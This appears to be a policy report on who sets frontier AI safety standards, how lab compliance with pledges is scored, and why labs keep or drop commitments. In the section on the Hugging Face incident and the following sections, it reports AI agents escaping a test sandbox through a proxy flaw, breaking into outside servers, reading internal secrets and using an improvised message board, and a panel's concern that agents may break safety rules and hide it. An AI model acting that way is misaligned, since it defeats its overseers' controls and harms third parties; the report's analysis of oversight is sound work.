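# Co-operative and state-led standard-setting for frontier AI: which designs secure compliance and which outsiders can contest

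## Who sets standards for frontier AI, and how the arrangements differ

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. They are developed by a handful of companies, known in the field as labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2023, governments and labs have been working out what a lab has to do before it releases such a model, how it should guard the model against theft, and whom it should tell when something goes wrong. Some of the resulting requirements are in statutes, some are in codes that labs helped to draft, and some are only in a policy that a lab published about itself and can rewrite at any time.

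A standard is a stated requirement for how a lab tests, secures, releases or reports on a model. It must be specific enough for someone else to check, and most of the difficulty is in making it so.

### From a promise to a rule someone can check

A requirement that labs test models for cyber-attack capability before release can vary in strictness. In its loosest form, a lab promises to test its models responsibly, and almost nothing it does could count as breaking the promise. A safety framework, which a lab writes and publishes itself, is firmer because it sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Readers can at least learn that the lab intends to test for hacking skill and how it plans to respond if it finds it.

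Legislators have largely converged on the same basic requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study that runs to June 2026, compares nine documents: six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, the voluntary commitments that leading companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine provide for a published safety framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks, and all six US bills cover cyber-attacks. But a duty to assess a risk does not specify how thorough the assessment must be. Similarly, the EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to evaluate them but, as CSIS notes, gives no specific compliance measures and leaves the detail to the code.

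For an outsider to check compliance, a rule would also have to specify which attacks the model must attempt, how many tries and how much computing time it gets, what result stops the release, who runs the test, and who receives the results. Even a small omission can affect the score. OpenAI (2026) describes running a cyber test without the filters that block risky requests in its public products, to estimate the most the model could do. A lab that left its filters on would probably record a lower score, and could still truthfully say it had tested the model.

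Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* offers a usable test of whether a rule is specific enough, which is whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. Otherwise, the company ends up writing the standard. The law uses general language, the bodies that should make it specific deliver late or never, and the company documents its own interpretation. If a dispute reaches court, the company may be judged by that documentation because there is no other standard. The paper's examples come from AI in hiring and public benefits, where European standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline and American employers still work from 1978 guidelines designed for paper-and-pencil aptitude tests. The same problem is likely to arise with frontier models, and is perhaps worse there, since fewer people outside the labs could write the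 missing detail.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a cyber test of this kind went wrong. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could exploit software flaws. The models were working as agents, acting over many steps with software tools. They ran in an isolated environment whose only outside link was a proxy for installing software packages. The agents found an unknown flaw in that proxy, reached the open internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*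 (2026), the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

A rule requiring labs to test for cyber-attack capability before release would not have prevented the intrusion, because OpenAI was already running such a test. A duty that begins at release would also have missed the prototype, the main driver of the intrusion, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

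By the end of September, Google, Anthropic and Meta had also confirmed that models had got out of their test environments, as the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) records, and Australia's prime minister had disclosed that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal in June. An Australian government review later found that the agent had reached no sensitive personal data. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that the incidents it describes at OpenAI and Anthropic all happened during testing, before any customer had the systems. That limits the harm, but it also means the risk arises at a stage outsiders seldom see.

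The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, devoted its first brief to the July incident. Its gravest concern, set out in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is that the way developers now train agents can leave them with goals of their own, and that such agents may break safety rules they have understood and then hide it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that a failure at one lab could spread across borders. That may make safety a problem for states to handle together and not only for each company's management, which is roughly how the question of who sets the standards reached heads of government in 2026.

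### What makes standards hard to set from outside

Labs know things about their models that no regulator knows. On 27 June, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board. The public learned of these warnings from OpenAI's own report in late August. OpenAI brought in two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the June alert. Hiring better engineers would help a regulator understand such evidence, but would not by itself give the regulator access to it.

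Standards can also go out of date quickly. A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers, and most drafters have done this by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's law applies above 10^26 operations, if the developer also had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counts three models above that compute threshold as of May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all released in 2025. Either the stronger models released since then needed less compute, or outsiders can no longer estimate how much they used, and both possibilities are a problem for whoever has to apply the law.

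Drafters have tried to make the rules flexible. New York's legislators at one stage named distilled models, smaller models that learn from the outputs of larger ones, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable one in January 2025. They later removed the reference, and CSIS suggests this was because they saw that it could easily fail to cover the next technique. The EU's AI Office can instead designate a smaller model directly, which is quicker but gives officials more discretion.

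Rivalry discourages thorough testing, because a lab that spends an extra month on it may see a competitor release first. Labs sometimes accept that risk. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, a decision Fladgate describes as rare. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that labs already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, evidently thinks those incentives are too weak, since he asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that labs could coordinate on safety standards. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned of "moat digging", meaning rules that protect the leading firms.

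Ferguson's worry is a version of capture, which occurs when a rule-maker or verifier favours the interests of those it is meant to oversee. A verifier is any body other than the lab that checks whether the lab meets a standard. Capture need not involve anything improper. Just Security observes that industry members of standards working groups have an incentive to keep specifications loose, and an understaffed committee may accept their wording because nobody else has offered any.

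### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Five questions bring out the differences between arrangements: who writes the standard, whom it binds, who checks, who punishes, and who may object.

The formal author of a standard may not be the source of its content. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored labs' existing practices became law. The same companies, academics and campaign groups took part in the European and American processes, and voices from the Global South were missing from both.

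A voluntary code binds those who sign it, while a statute binds everyone who falls within its definitions, which vary from one law to another. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors. Its successor, S.B. 53, applies only to developers.

Checking has been the most contested of the five. Drafts of both the New York and California laws required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement from both. California now requires only that a lab disclose whether it used an outside evaluator, so a lab that didn't use one can comply by saying so. Illinois kept the requirement for outside evaluation.

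Plans tend to be least detailed about punishment. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, but as of late September they had not specified its enforcement powers, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

A right to comment on a proposal is worth little when its main rules are still undefined. Canada's proposed AI law, which lapsed in 2025, left officials to define its central terms after enactment. Unions, academics, companies and campaign groups all complained that they could not evaluate the bill because the rules it would impose did not yet exist.

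### A range, with most arrangements in the middle

In a co-operative design, labs help write the standard that binds them, either alone or with civil society and government. In a state-led design, a government or legislature sets the standard and a public authority enforces it. The table orders the arrangements from most co-operative to most state-led, as they stood in early December 2026. The American entries draw on CSIS, a survey by the lawyer Tam in *United States*, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

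| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs' safety frameworks | Each lab | Voluntary, unless a law requires one | In use |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Three labs | Industry self-regulation | Planned |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | White House and six companies | Voluntary | First deadlines at the end of 2026 |
| US federal pre-release testing | Government and labs, by agreement | Voluntary | In use |
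| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Legislature, then a joint code | Binding duties, voluntary code | In force |
| California S.B. 53 | Legislature | Binding | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Legislature | Binding | From January 2027 |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Legislature | Binding | Audits from 2028 |
| Bills in Congress | Legislature | Binding if passed | Not law |

The rows overlap. California's law is state-led by any ordinary reading, but its central duty is to publish a safety framework that the lab writes itself, and the law leaves much of the content to the lab. The EU deliberately combines state-led and co-operative standard-setting, which lawyers call co-regulation. The statute sets the duty, a jointly written code supplies the detail, and a public authority handles enforcement.

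### Two ways for an arrangement to succeed

Compliance means meeting a standard in practice, not just signing it or publishing a policy about it. It is durable if it continues when it becomes harder to sustain, for example when a rival releases first or a government changes. Britain offers an example of compliance that did not last. For about two years, most major labs, including Anthropic, voluntarily let government safety bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test new models before or shortly after release. Then Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute for pre-release testing, which Fladgate describes as a first for a major model.

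Contestation means that an outside group uses a procedure that obliges someone to answer its objection to a standard or to a lab's conduct. An outside group here is an organisation with a stake in the standard but no control over it, such as a campaign group, a small developer, a union or an academic team. Public criticism alone does not qualify. Critics objected publicly to Anthropic's decision, but a voluntary scheme gave them no procedure that would oblige the company to reply.

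An arrangement can secure compliance without giving outsiders a clear way to contest it. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, which went further than the order required. Because this was a one-off order, it doesn't show whether compliance would last under a standing arrangement. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the restriction and about how anyone could have it reviewed.

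An arrangement can let outsiders contest a lab's compliance without constraining what the lab does. Suppose a statute let any campaign group file a complaint that a lab had departed from its safety framework, and required an official to answer within 60 days, but left the lab free to decide what the framework said. A lab under pressure from a rival could weaken its framework the week before a release, and the official would then have to reply, correctly, that the lab had complied.

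An arrangement that secures compliance may still be hard for outsiders to contest, partly because the two goals call for different handling of information. Most of the laws and codes that CSIS compares let a lab redact its published safety framework to protect commercial secrets. A verifier bound to confidentiality can read the full text and may get franker answers from the lab's engineers because nothing will leak. A campaign group has only the redacted version and has to object without knowing what the missing passages contain.

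## Measuring whether labs comply, and for how long

Most of what the public knows about a lab's compliance comes from the lab itself. It signs a pledge, publishes a safety framework and describes the tests it says it ran on each new model. Anyone checking whether a lab meets its commitments has to separate what it promised from what it did, and much of what it did is not public.

1. Break the standard into items that a stranger could mark as met or not met, such as "publish the cyber test results on the day of release".
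2. For each item, record separately whether the lab signed up to it, wrote it into a policy, did it, and got the intended result.
3. Where outsiders cannot see what the lab did, write "unknown", not a pass or a fail.
4. Score again at later dates, and keep the old wording of the standard, since labs revise their policies.
5. Ask whether the lab would have done the same thing without the standard.

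Whether a model causes harm is often better evidence about how well a standard works than about whether the lab complied with it. A lab can run its tests and still cause harm, as happened when OpenAI's cyber test led to the Hugging Face intrusion. A lab can also skip its tests and release a model that happens to harm nobody.

Signing and publishing are easy by comparison, so a signature on a pledge, or on the EU's code of practice, is evidence only of adoption. Symbolic compliance means adopting the outward form of a standard without changing conduct. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, uses the economists' term "cheap talk" for commitments that take no effort to announce and that the company will probably not honour. Inattentive readers make symbolic compliance easier. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum,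 complains that people credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with having safety plans but paid almost no attention to what the plans said or whether the companies followed them.

The fifth step is difficult because of selection. Companies choose whether to sign a voluntary pledge, and those that already do what it requires give up the least by signing. Signatories may therefore look better than other companies even if the pledge changed nothing. It helps a little to check whether the practice began before the pledge and whether similar companies that never signed also follow it. But if companies give up nothing by signing, some may sign with no plan to follow through, so the signatories can include both companies that already complied and companies that don't intend to.

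### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments cover areas such as red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), watermarks for AI-made images, and the security of model weights, the files a thief would need to run a trained model. The White House created no mechanism for monitoring compliance.

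In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on about three quarters, and settled the rest with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. For instance, it is hard to say what would count as failing to "protect children".

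Companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

The best result, 92%, was for watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-made content. That average is inflated because half of the companies developed no audio or image models and passed by default. The other eight averaged 84%. The worst result was for weight security, which averaged 17% according to the paper's abstract and 22.9% according to its results section. The whole gap seems to come from Palantir, which has a zero in the text and full marks in the table. The next lowest result was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

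Companies' scores on information sharing depend heavily on which stage is measured. All 16 companies passed the item on joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only seven passed the item on a forum that actually shares information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the item on sharing with government, because they had agreed to let the institute test their models. Even these agreements are better evidence of a commitment than of sharing, since an agreement to allow access doesn't show what the institute received.

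The study's main limit is that it counts only public disclosure. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it said nothing. Companies have the best reason to stay silent about weight security, because a detailed account of their defences helps attackers. Wang and colleagues reply that each weight-security item was publicly met by at least one company, so the others could probably say more without harm. That seems right, but it doesn't show what the silent companies were doing, so their low scores are best read as "unknown".

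The scoring was also generous in places. Companies got credit for a constructive step even if they did something contrary elsewhere. Meta earned the point on protecting children for working with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study by Wang and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the commitments from the signers' existing habits, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that did not sign. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing business practices were a better fit, which would be a selection effect. Larger companies may also publish more about everything.

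### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The pledge made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 is easier to check, because it set a deadline for publishing a specific document. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The pledge's text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), divides fairly well into items that can be scored. On thresholds alone, a scorer can check whether the framework defines an intolerable level of risk, explains how the company chose that level, gives examples, and provides for monitoring how close a model is to it. The most demanding promise is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep the risk below its threshold.

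The organisers did not check compliance at the deadline. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the Paris programme included no follow-up with the companies that had made the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, did check. It found that ten of the 16 companies had not fulfilled every component, and gave none of them a grade above B-. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) breaks the Midas Project's results down into six companies that had met the commitments fully, four that had met them partly, and six that had fallen short.

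Around ten of the original 16 had probably published a framework by the deadline. This is consistent with an early version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by the research organisation METR, which shows ten with a published framework, although xAI's was only a draft.

Later counts differ, mostly because they use different denominators. The UK government added signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, and there are now 20. By December 2025 twelve of them had published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that had not, including all three Chinese signatories, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names only six. The two companies it leaves out are evidently IBM and Samsung, which METR lists as borderline cases. IBM had summarised its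 existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Anyone scoring compliance has to decide in advance whether such documents count.

Some of the frameworks would have existed without the pledge. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before Seoul, which leaves seven of the ten that the pledge may have prompted. Several of those seven came out around the time of the Paris summit, which is decent evidence that the deadline had an effect. This may be the best evidence that any voluntary pledge has changed what labs do, though it shows a change only in what they publish.

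All 20 signatories promised to stop in the extreme case, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds conditions for halting deployment in only nine of the twelve published policies, and conditions for halting development in eight. Seven include a commitment to test models in a way that does not underestimate what they can do.

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the same twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's came first with 34%, Cohere's came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are deliberately demanding, so the low scores partly reflect a young industry. But a company that matched its best peer on each criterion would have scored 51%, which suggests that most could do much better by adopting provisions already in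 use. Frameworks lost marks for phrases like "may consider", which leave a lab free to do nothing. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. The paper discloses this and publishes its reasoning for every score, so readers can check the grading.

A high mark in such a review doesn't show that a lab follows its framework, because the review assesses only the text. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the usual report even though its framework committed it to share evaluation results. xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, published in August 2025, no longer included those thresholds, so readers need the draft to see that Grok 4 had crossed them.

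### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to information sharing. Staff gathered public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each domain, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. The overall results appear below beside those of the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

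| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F |

Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), two of the companies near the bottom, were among the original 16 Seoul signatories. Sixteen months after the deadline, the institute still found no published framework from either.

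The index is an imperfect measure of compliance because it grades companies against the panel's idea of good practice, not their own promises. A company can lose marks for its military contracts or its stance on legislation without having broken any commitment. Outsiders also cannot recompute the results because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential and lets each reviewer choose the weights. The institute's own position is publicly known, and the panel includes the president of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. These weaknesses do not make the grades wrong, but they make it easy for a company to dispute a grade it dislikes.

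Small changes between editions mean little, because the institute added two indicators between December and July, and OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just under the 2.3 needed for a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the report to suggest that the voluntary system has begun to erode. The leading companies' grades are weak support for that, since Anthropic's score only went from 2.67 to 2.66. Better support comes from the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided policy pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- over the same months, although the company had dropped its pause pledge in between, so an average over many indicators can hide the loss of the commitment that would have been hardest to keep.

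The index also shows how much outsiders miss. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of evaluations and its work with external testers. Less than six weeks after the index's cut-off, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of those evaluations. One of the company's internal warnings predated the cut-off but was not yet public, so the panel could not consider it.

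A lab's ranking depends on what the scorer counts. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework made more explicit commitments. The index puts Google DeepMind ahead because it also counts research and other conduct. The first kind of score is better for finding out what a lab has committed to do, but checking whether the lab kept each commitment requires evidence of its conduct.

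### A worked score

Suppose a lab called Tarnfield signed a pledge in 2024 and published its framework before the deadline. The framework contains all six items the pledge required, listed below. Tarnfield then released two models, the second shortly after a rival released a stronger one.

| Item | In the framework | Model 1, March 2025 | Model 2, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for cyber-attack capability before release | Yes | Done | Done |
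| Switch off product filters during the test | Yes | Done | Unknown |
| Give an outside evaluator two weeks with the model before release | Yes | Done | Not done |
| Hold the release if the model crosses the threshold | Yes | Not triggered | Not done |
| Limit access to the weights to named staff | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Publish the test results on release day | Yes | Done | Not done |

Tarnfield's adoption score is six out of six, or 100%, on both dates. For compliance, the scorer leaves out items that were not triggered and gives a range, counting the unknowns first as failures and then as passes. Model 1 scores between 80% and 100%, with four of five items confirmed. Model 2 scores between 17% and 50%, with one of six confirmed.

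Scoring the threshold item requires a judgement because Tarnfield raised its threshold nine days before releasing Model 2, and the model fell just below the new one. The table uses the old threshold. Under the new one, the item would count as not triggered, and the range for Model 2 would improve to between 20% and 60%.

The cyber test was the only item that Tarnfield demonstrably met both times, and it had been running such tests since 2022, two years before it signed the pledge. So by February 2026, an outsider could not identify anything that Tarnfield was doing because of the pledge.

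## Working out whether a lab has reason to keep a commitment

Tarnfield, the invented lab in the scoring example, dropped its outside evaluation after a rival released a stronger model. Two calculations help to show whether a lab in that position had any reason to do otherwise. The first compares what a lab gains by breaking a rule with what it can expect to lose. The second tests whether rivals can hold each other to a rule that nobody else enforces. Both treat the lab as a single decision-maker that cares only about its own payoff. That is too cynical about some labs, but a rule also has to work on companies that don't mean well.

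### How large a fine has to be

A lab is better off breaking a rule if the gain (G) is larger than the fine (F) multiplied by the chance that a regulator catches and fines the lab (p), plus any other losses (L), or G > p × F + L.

Suppose Tarnfield has a turnover of $60 billion a year and gained $450 million by skipping the two-week evaluation, because customers could buy the model sooner. Suppose also, for now, that the other losses are zero.

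1. Find the largest possible fine. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models, which for Tarnfield is $1.8 billion.
2. Divide the gain by the fine. $450 million divided by $1.8 billion is 0.25, so the break-even chance is 25%. If Tarnfield thinks the chance of a fine is lower than that, skipping the test pays.
3. Repeat with a fine that a regulator might really impose. At 1% of turnover, or $600 million, the break-even chance rises to 75%.
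4. Estimate the actual chance. Someone has to notice the missing test, the regulator has to prove it, and officials have to decide to fine. If each of these is as likely as not, the chance is one in eight, or 12.5%.

Tarnfield would therefore skip the test even under the EU maximum. The third step matters because regulators rarely impose maximum fines. Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, then a record under the EU's privacy law, but the fine was roughly 1% of Meta's turnover and the law allowed 4%.

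California's S.B. 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Even if Tarnfield were certain to be fined for one violation, it would keep $449 million of its $450 million gain, so the fine would not deter it. A court would have to find 450 separate violations to cancel the gain.

Other losses then have to make up the missing $449 million. Customers might leave or engineers might resign, but investors could matter more than either. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts its value soon afterwards at around $1.3 trillion. A 0.035% fall in the share price would therefore cost shareholders about $450 million. But investors may equally reward a lab for releasing early, so a regulator can't rely on them. An order to withdraw the model is more dependable because it takes away the gain.

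Court damages after a disaster are a weak deterrent too. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that labs will discount their liability for catastrophes because they could never pay it in full. A company can lose only what it owns, so once damages exceed its assets, a larger disaster costs it nothing more.

### When rivals can hold each other to a rule

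Suppose there is no regulator, and two labs decide at each release whether to run a costly test. If both run it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both skip it, each gets 1, because accidents and public distrust hurt both. If only one skips it, that lab gets 5 by releasing first and the other gets 0. In a single round, each lab does better by skipping the test, whatever the other does.

Repetition can change this. Suppose each lab runs the test every round until the other skips it, then stops for good. A lab that skips now gains 2 in that round, because it gets 5 instead of 3, but it loses 2 in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 3.

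Whether the lab keeps co-operating depends on how much weight it gives each round compared with the one before. At a weight of 0.5, the later losses are 1, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, and add up to 2, the same as the gain from skipping. Co-operation therefore holds only if the weight is 0.5 or more. In general, the minimum weight is the gain from skipping (here 5 − 3) divided by the difference between the payoffs for skipping alone and skipping together (here 5 − 1).

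The weight a lab gives to next year's profits depends partly on the chance that there will be another round. A lab might value next year's profits at 90% of this year's but see a 50% chance that one company will have won the race by then. Its weight is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is low enough that it skips the test.

Small changes to the example make co-operation harder to sustain:

| Change | Minimum weight |
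|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| A decisive lead raises the payoff for skipping alone from 5 to 9 | 0.75 |
| The other lab notices a skipped test one round late | 0.71 |
| A lab outside the arrangement cuts the payoff for joint compliance from 3 to 2 | 0.75 |

The figure for a decisive lead is probably too low. A lab that gets far enough ahead no longer cares what its rivals do, so they can't threaten it effectively.

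Late detection matters because the lab that skips gets its payoff of 5 twice before anyone responds. OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a legally binding agreement to probe each other's models for weaknesses, which might shorten the delay. But as Fladgate describes the terms, the agreement would cover only commercially available models, so it would not have applied to the research prototype behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

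Labs also have to agree on what they are trying to avoid, but nobody knows where the threshold for catastrophe is with AI. Mengesha cites experiments with climate games, in which players pay into a common fund to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When players didn't know where the threshold was, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to co-operate and understood the stakes.

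The payoffs also leave out how retaliation affects the public. If a lab responds to a rival's skipped safety test by skipping its own, the public gets two untested models, whereas retaliation in a price-fixing cartel at least lowers prices for customers. A lab that cares about safety may be unwilling to retaliate this way, and its rivals can guess this.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's safety framework, the first that any lab published, is a useful test of the second calculation. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

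Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The existing safeguards stayed in place, but protecting model weights against the most capable state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation for the industry.

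Anthropic's main reason was competition from labs outside the arrangement. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

Cost was another reason for the change. In the post announcing it, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had put its current safeguards in place in May 2025, alone and at reasonable cost, but that some stricter safeguards might be impossible without collective action.

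The thresholds had also turned out to be vague. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were released before the trials finished. If Anthropic can't tell whether its own model has crossed a threshold, a rival is unlikely to be able to check.

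The calculation largely explains why Anthropic kept the commitments it could manage and dropped the one likely to become very burdensome. It explains the timing less well, because the company conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. No rival had broken a shared pause, because none had been agreed. Anthropic seems to have expected co-operation to fail later and adjusted in advance, as the model predicts for a lab that gives little weight to future rounds.

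Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that footnotes in earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already let the company loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. The 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

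Other labs wrote similar clauses. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly announce the adjustment and judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 presented some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they do much less good if only one company adopts them.

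These clauses are a weak version of the threat that sustains co-operation in the model, because a rival that is racing ahead doesn't obviously suffer when Anthropic or OpenAI relaxes its own safeguards. Mengesha similarly complains that Anthropic's clause is conditional and transparent but only loosens commitments.

Version 3.0 partly reverses Anthropic's earlier approach. Williams and Freund explain that the company used to start from strict safeguards that it might lower, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any more effective safeguard a rival uses, if it can do so at similar cost. This gives rivals more reason to strengthen their own safeguards, since Anthropic may follow, though every lab could end up waiting for another to go first.

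### Whether the change was a broken promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, defends it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might if rivals made no similar commitments. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A more critical commenter on the LessWrong copy recalls Anthropic employees insisting more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

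The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard every lab's safety pledges as worthless. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive. They think an openly weaker policy is better than a strict one that Anthropic wouldn't follow, and they note that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. But they worry that other labs will weaken their own policies without adopting the risk reports that Anthropic introduced alongside the change.

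Williams and Freund seem right that candour has some value, particularly to anyone trying to score compliance. But they also thought Anthropic would probably never have paused under the old policy. If so, the pledge was never durable, and rewriting the policy mostly revealed this.

Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 is harder to explain with the payoffs above. According to Scripps News, the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model from November to January, gaining six weeks for staffing and technical changes. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delays costly. A lab that cared only about releasing first would not accept such delays while its rivals carried on.

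Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a reason for a lab to comply alone, which he calls a race to the top. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, complying alone is worth more than the 0 in the example. The evidence is mostly his own account, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore draws rivals into a race on capabilities as well as on safety, and that the harm outweighs the benefit if Anthropic's own safety standard is too low.

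The delay was also Anthropic's own choice. When it revised its policy in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, so it was also free to resume.

### The threat of legislation

The prospect of future legislation can give a lab reason to keep a voluntary commitment. If the lab expects a scandal to lead to a statute it would dislike, the expected loss from that statute belongs among the "other losses" in the first calculation.

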